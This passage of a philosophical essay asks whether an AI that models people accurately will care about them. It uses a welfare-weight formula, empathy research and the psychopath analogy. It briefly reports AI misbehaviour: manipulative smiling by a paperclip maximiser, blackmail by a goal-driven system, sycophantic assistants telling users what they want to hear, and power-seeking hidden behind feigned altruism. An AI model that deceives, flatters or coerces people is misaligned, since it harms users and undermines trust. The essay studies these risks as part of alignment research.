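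The evidence from brain damage and psychopathy supports the first premise less well than people often assume. No group of patients has clearly kept a normal understanding of others while losing all concern for them, and researchers dispute how much empathy psychopathic people lack. The best evidence, from patients with vmPFC damage, shows only that people can give a stranger's welfare less weight.

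But the premise only requires that this happens to some people some of the time, and there are everyday examples. In a comment on *Against empathy-by-default*, a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, one reader describes coming from behind to beat a stronger opponent at a strategy game. The reader imagines the opponent's dismay and chuckles gleefully. Little is at stake in a game, and the same reader feels sorry for opponents who try hard and are outmatched. Still, an ordinary person can model someone's feelings and, for a moment, feel the opposite of concern.

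### A weight on another person's welfare

Suppose an agent, human or artificial, can do something that will gain it 2 units of welfare and cost another person 5. It predicts both figures correctly. It then scores the act by adding its own gain to the other person's loss, multiplied by a weight *w*:

score = 2 + *w* × (−5)

Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent goes ahead only if the score is above 0.

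| Weight *w* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | Restraint: her loss counts as much as the agent's own would |
| 0 | 2 | Indifference: the agent acts, and would do so however much she lost |
| −1 | 7 | Cruelty: the agent acts, and counts her loss as a further gain |

The agent's choice changes at a weight of 0.4, where the score is 0. The indifferent agent and the cruel one both hurt her here, but they would act differently if the act left the agent 1 worse off instead of 2 better off. The indifferent agent would then score the act −1 and leave her alone, while the cruel agent would score it 4 and still hurt her.

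All three agents make the same prediction, so the prediction can't explain why they behave differently. A better prediction wouldn't make them more alike either, because understanding makes cruelty more effective as well as concern. Suppose they had all underestimated her loss as 1. The agent with a weight of 1 would have gone ahead by mistake, and learning the true figure would stop it. The correction wouldn't affect the indifferent agent, and it would raise the cruel agent's score from 3 to 7.

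This supports the second step without any data from patients. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gives a similar example in *Sympathetic Minds*. An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips might need people's help. It could learn how they react much as someone learns which levers to pull on a complicated machine, and it might smile at them because that gets them to help.

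In the formula, *w* can be set independently of the predictions, but the two may be connected in a mind that has learned about people from experience. Perhaps learning to predict people well tends to push *w* above 0.

### Empathy by default

In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit gives two reasons to expect such a connection. First, other people are the most important part of our surroundings and are very hard to predict, but each of us has a brain that is extremely good at simulating a human. The easiest way to guess what someone will do is to use our own brain to simulate being in her situation. This activates some of the same bodily reactions and goals in us, so we end up with similar feelings. Second, people learn a great deal by imitation. He thinks the brain has a powerful system for mirroring what others do, and that this mirroring also leads to empathy.

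If Kulveit is right, the telephone salesman can't work out how frightened the widow is without becoming slightly afraid himself. That would be affective empathy but not yet concern, since he could relieve his fear by hanging up. But it would give him some reason to want her to feel better.

Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, reaches a similar conclusion from how brains learn what to want. A brain has only a few built-in rewards and punishments, such as food and pain, but it has to judge many new situations. So it learns a *reward model*, which predicts how good or bad a situation will be from the brain's representation of it. Storing every idea separately for oneself and for other people would be wasteful, so the brain represents "I burn my hand" and "she burns her hand" in similar ways. The reward model has learned that the first is bad and treats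 the second as bad too, so even a purely selfish learner would dislike seeing someone else get burned.

Millidge points out that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species closely related to ours, as we would expect if the spillover depends on similarity. Rats will also give up food if getting it gives another rat a shock. But we would expect much the same if a specific mechanism for caring about relatives and allies had evolved.

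Byrnes replies that the spillover wouldn't last. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking tofu won't make anyone keep liking feta after tasting it. The brain learns that they are different foods and values them separately. Similarly, Byrnes tastes tofu and feels full when he eats it, but not when his friend Ahmed does. A brain that can tell those situations apart will soon stop expecting a reward when Ahmed eats.

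This could happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small child gets 10 units of pleasure from a hug and, because the situations seem alike, expects 4 from seeing her brother hugged, but gets none. If each disappointment halves her expectation, it falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5. Byrnes accepts that a very young child may briefly feel this kind of spillover, but he doesn't think it can explain why adults care about one another.

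He accepts that people simulate one another's minds. He calls this "empathetic simulation" and thinks it can accompany any motive, including a wish to capture and torture someone.

The tofu example works better against Millidge than against Kulveit. In Millidge's account, the child makes a false prediction that experience can correct, but in Kulveit's, simulating someone's fear is unpleasant in itself, so there is no error to correct. Byrnes answers that the unpleasantness would be slight. A callous man who sees Ahmed get punched might picture being punched himself, but he would quickly remember that nobody is hitting him. Passing discomfort seems too weak to explain why some people endure torture for others. Another reader adds that anyone who finds the simulation unpleasant can stop simulating, especially if the other person has no power over him. The passer-by who hurried away from the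 injured cyclist did something similar.

One experiment counts somewhat against Byrnes. USC Dornsife reports that people came to care more about someone whose joy had become linked to a reward for themselves, and that they still did after the rewards stopped. If people soon unlearn any liking that no longer predicts a reward, their liking for this person should have faded. But it may have faded later, and the researchers used rewards to create the link, whereas Millidge thinks the link forms without them.

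Those who think empathy is the default also accept that people can turn it off. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* argues that we use the same circuits for our own emotions and for other people's, and so empathise with anyone we see as similar to ourselves unless we come to see them as an enemy or an outsider. Millidge also thinks people learn to suppress empathy for rivals. A soldier who has stopped feeling for the enemy still has to predict what the enemy will do. So even if concern comes by default, people can lose it and keep an accurate model of the other person.

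Millidge also accepts the second step for some possible minds. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. He writes that it could simulate a person's mind perfectly and have no empathy at all. His argument is therefore about whether concern tends to arise as a side effect in minds that have to learn what is valuable.

### What people have besides an accurate model

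If understanding isn't enough, people who care must have something else. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, proposes that they have an inborn circuit that makes a friend's happiness rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. He calls its output "sympathy reward". Seeing someone as an enemy reverses the effect, so that her suffering feels good, and seeing her as unimportant weakens it. In the formula, seeing her as a friend or an enemy determines the sign of *w*, and how important she seems determines its size.

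Byrnes thinks experience would gradually remove Millidge's spillover, so he has to explain why it doesn't also remove this reward. He compares it with the fear of spiders. Someone who sees a large spider and shuts her eyes is no safer, so it is useful for her brain to keep reacting with real alarm to the thought of a spider she can't see. Similarly, he suggests, the thought of a distant friend in trouble triggers a real unpleasant signal. Because the signal is real, the brain never learns that the thought is harmless.

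This brings Byrnes closer to Kulveit than the tofu example suggests. Both think that imagining someone's suffering can hurt. They disagree about whether the ability to simulate people is enough to produce that hurt or whether it requires a separate mechanism. Byrnes's circuit is hypothetical, and the existing evidence from patients can't show who is right, because an injury could damage either kind of system.

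A sympathy reward differs slightly from a weight on someone's welfare, because it depends on how well she seems to be doing. Suppose an agent has a weight of 1 but applies it only to harm it sees. If it avoids looking, it counts the harm as 0, scores the act as 2 + 1 × 0 = 2, and goes ahead. An agent that gave weight to her actual welfare would count the 5 units it expects her to lose, whether or not it had to watch. Byrnes accepts that sympathy gives people a reason to look away from suffering, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine or doesn't matter. He therefore asks why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, because others would admire them for it.

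Matthew Barnett, in the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default*, gives self-interest a larger role. He argues that in a society with good laws, most people do better by helping others than by hurting them. He thinks they come to treat this useful rule as a moral one, and so don't abandon it as soon as their situation changes. Byrnes objects that people don't turn every useful habit into a moral rule. For example, wearing shoes that fit is nearly always a good idea, but nobody thinks it's immoral to wear tight ones. He thinks people also have an inborn drive to follow the norms of those they admire. Barnett agrees that only some habits become moral rules, and suggests these are the habits that help people trust each other.

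Barnett also thinks that most people care about distant strangers, but only a little when helping them would require a large sacrifice. This fits the finding that even healthy people were less willing to work for a stranger's reward than for their own. A typical human *w* is therefore a modest standard for AI. Someone with a *w* of 0.1 for strangers would score the act in the example at 1.5 and go ahead with it.

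The third premise holds whichever of these accounts is right, because sympathy, inborn drives and moral habits all involve more than predicting what others feel. But it covers so many possibilities that it helps little in working out what a caring AI system would need.

### The psychopath analogy

Writers often state the fourth premise by comparing AI with psychopaths. In an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that AI can't share a person's feelings, because it doesn't know what it is like to feel anything. It can still recognise emotions, imitate empathy and use these abilities to manipulate people, as psychopaths do in the popular imagination. But psychopaths set their own purposes, whereas designers set those of an AI system.

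Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, argues that AI systems and psychopaths are both "amoral calculators", which lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can work out how to reach their goals. She is writing about psychopaths who are callous but not impulsive and may do well in business. She takes AI systems to be "rational agents", designed to achieve a given goal as well as possible. Such a system, given the goal of winning at chess, will blackmail its opponent if that would help.

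Nerantzi acknowledges that psychopaths and AI systems resemble each other for different reasons. Psychopaths are conscious and could in principle have moral emotions, while she thinks AI systems lack them because they aren't sentient. She relies on the standard account of psychopathy, which recent reviews dispute.

One of her own examples suggests a further difference between people and machines. A patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot became emotionally numb after frontal lobe damage. He also made poor decisions, taking foolish risks, and could hardly choose a date for a doctor's appointment. People seem to need emotion to pursue their own interests as well as to care about others. A chess program chooses moves well without emotion, so what happens to a person who loses emotion is a poor guide to what a machine without it will do.

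Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*. They argue that a language model has no affective machinery, rather than machinery that has been blunted. They think the human evidence shows only that we can study what an AI system produces separately from what it feels.

The objection also changes what we should expect from a system that doesn't care. A psychopathic man's *w* is close to 0, but he still has needs and ambitions, so his own gain counts in the formula, and that makes him dangerous. A language model has no hunger, debts or rivals, though its training or instructions can lead it to act as if it did. If neither its own gain nor the widow's loss counts, it has no reason to defraud her. Indifference becomes dangerous when something else counts, such as a task the system will do almost anything to complete.

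However, the claim that language models have no affective machinery may be too strong, because the emotion representations that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude affect its behaviour. Fabes and colleagues could reply that representing an emotion is not the same as having one, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains how a system could do the first without the second. Human writing contains a lot of information about how fear, anger and shame are related, so a model that learns to predict it will pick up those relations. The representations then influence what the model writes because it uses them to predict text. To show that the emotions are the system's own, researchers would need to find states that depend on what has happened to the system itself, not only on what it learned about human emotions.

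Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compare Claude's representations with what emotions do in people. Emotions help people interpret a situation, and Claude's representations partly do this. But a frightened person also focuses on the threat, decides faster and gets ready to run, and these changes outlast the first glimpse of danger. They find no such lasting reorganisation in Claude. Steering did change how likely Claude was to choose blackmail, but that is a change in response, and they would want to see lasting changes in several processes at once. They don't require a body or even conscious feeling. For example, a crowd facing a common threat can become more alert and decide faster, although its fear is spread over many people.

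There is also less reason to expect default empathy in a language model than in a person. Yudkowsky points out that an AI system needn't put itself in anyone's position, because it could build a separate model of each person. Claude does something in between. Its representations of the other person's emotions are almost unrelated to those it uses for the speaker's, but they seem to include something of how the speaker might react. This could help Claude write a fitting reply, but Millidge's spillover requires a much closer overlap. Millidge was hopeful that AI systems trained on human writing would represent people's experiences much as they represent their own, though he noted that a system spread across a data centre exists very differently from a person with a body.

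The comparison with psychopaths leaves out another route to concern, which is training on human writing. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text. To predict both a bereavement volunteer's letters and a fraudster's emails, it has to learn how people respond when they care about others and when they don't. In effect, it learns to continue the behaviour of people with many different values of *w*. Developers then train it to act as one kind of character, usually a helpful assistant. They don't have to design concern from nothing, because the model has already learned what concerned people do.

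The second stage of training doesn't necessarily select for concern, though. Fabes and colleagues explain that developers commonly have people compare possible answers, train a separate model to imitate their judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with them to an accurate one, and that five widely used assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Such training can lead a model to favour the user's approval over the user's welfare. An answer that pleases a user is often also good for them, but a man who hopes his chest pains are nothing to worry about may welcome reassurance when he needs to see a doctor.

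The fourth premise therefore holds only in a limited sense. For both people and AI systems, making an accurate prediction does not determine how they will use it. But there is little reason to think that the same things determine this in AI systems as in people, or that lacking them has the same effects.

### Conduct, motive and feeling

The last step follows fairly directly from the second, as long as modelling people doesn't bring concern for them with it in the system in question. The evidence from patients and psychopaths, and the comparison with them, are then unnecessary to the argument. But "something beyond accurate modelling" means something different for each sense of care.

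Caring conduct requires only that something, such as a rule, an instruction or a threat, leads the system to choose helpful actions. If harming the other person brings a guaranteed fine of 3, the indifferent agent scores the act at 2 − 3 = −1 and holds back, just as the caring agent does. If the chance of being caught is only 50%, the expected fine is 1.5, the score rises to 0.5 and the indifferent agent goes ahead. In the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes argues that kindness that lasts only while it benefits the system is not enough to make a very capable AI safe.

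Experiments on Claude suggest that training can also improve a model's conduct without improving its understanding of people. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) argues that training a model with external rewards can make it behave kindly but doesn't give it a genuine motive to be kind. A model that wanted power, for example, might learn to appear altruistic. That could happen, but the origin of a motive doesn't show whether it is genuine. Evolution favoured parents who cared for their children because those children were more likely to survive, yet most parents love their children for their own sake. Rewards in training might likewise produce a system that values people's welfare or one that values only the reward, and the two could behave identically throughout training.

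Caring about another person requires valuing their good for its own sake. Prediction can't supply this concern, because an indifferent or cruel agent can make the same predictions as a caring one. The concern must also remain stable when nobody is watching or the task is urgent.

Even a stable weight could attach to the wrong thing. An agent that gave weight only to how happy people feel might secretly put antidepressants in an unhappy man's drink, which Byrnes lists among the temptations of sympathy when nothing else restrains it. A large weight isn't enough to protect people either. With a *w* of 1, the agent in the example would refuse to take 5 from someone to gain 2, but it would take 5 to gain 6, since 6 − 5 = 1. Most of us would not feel well cared for by a friend who would empty our bank account whenever he could make slightly better use of the money. A caring system would also have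 to respect limits on what it may do to one person to benefit itself or others.

The argument doesn't show that an AI system must feel anything in order to care, because its third premise allows the missing ingredient to be valuation instead of affect. Nerantzi reviews research suggesting that moral emotions are crucial to moral behaviour in people, but feelings may be only how evolution happened to motivate us. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution could have given our ancestors an abstract desire for their relatives to get what they want. But that would have required some definition of "wanting", and our ancestors could already mirror one another, so feeling what a relative felt was a shorter step. Engineers don't have to take the same path, but they still have to define what is good for someone.

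Some philosophers who doubt the value of empathy still think that morality depends on feeling. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz argues that moral judgment neither requires empathy nor gets its force from it, but he gives that role to other emotions, such as anger and disgust. Kennett comes closer to the idea of a motive without feeling, but no human case shows whether a person can give stable weight to others' welfare without feeling.

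A system without feelings would at least need substitutes for some of what feelings do. Worry keeps a mother listening for a sick child's breathing when nobody has asked her to, and guilt makes a man go back and repair the harm he did. An AI system might keep watch and repair harm in these ways if the weight it gave to people's welfare also determined what it looked for and what it returned to. By Goldenberg and Gross's standards, a system that reorganised its processing in this way might even count as having emotions, whether or not it was conscious.

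For some purposes, this would still not be enough. Misselhorn argues that people who need care or therapy deserve recognition from someone who can really understand their suffering, and that giving them only a machine treats them as objects. A system that reliably gave weight to a lonely patient's welfare might notice that she had stopped eating, call her doctor and persuade her son to visit. If she also wanted someone to feel sorry that she was lonely, a system that felt nothing could not do that, but it might find a person who could.
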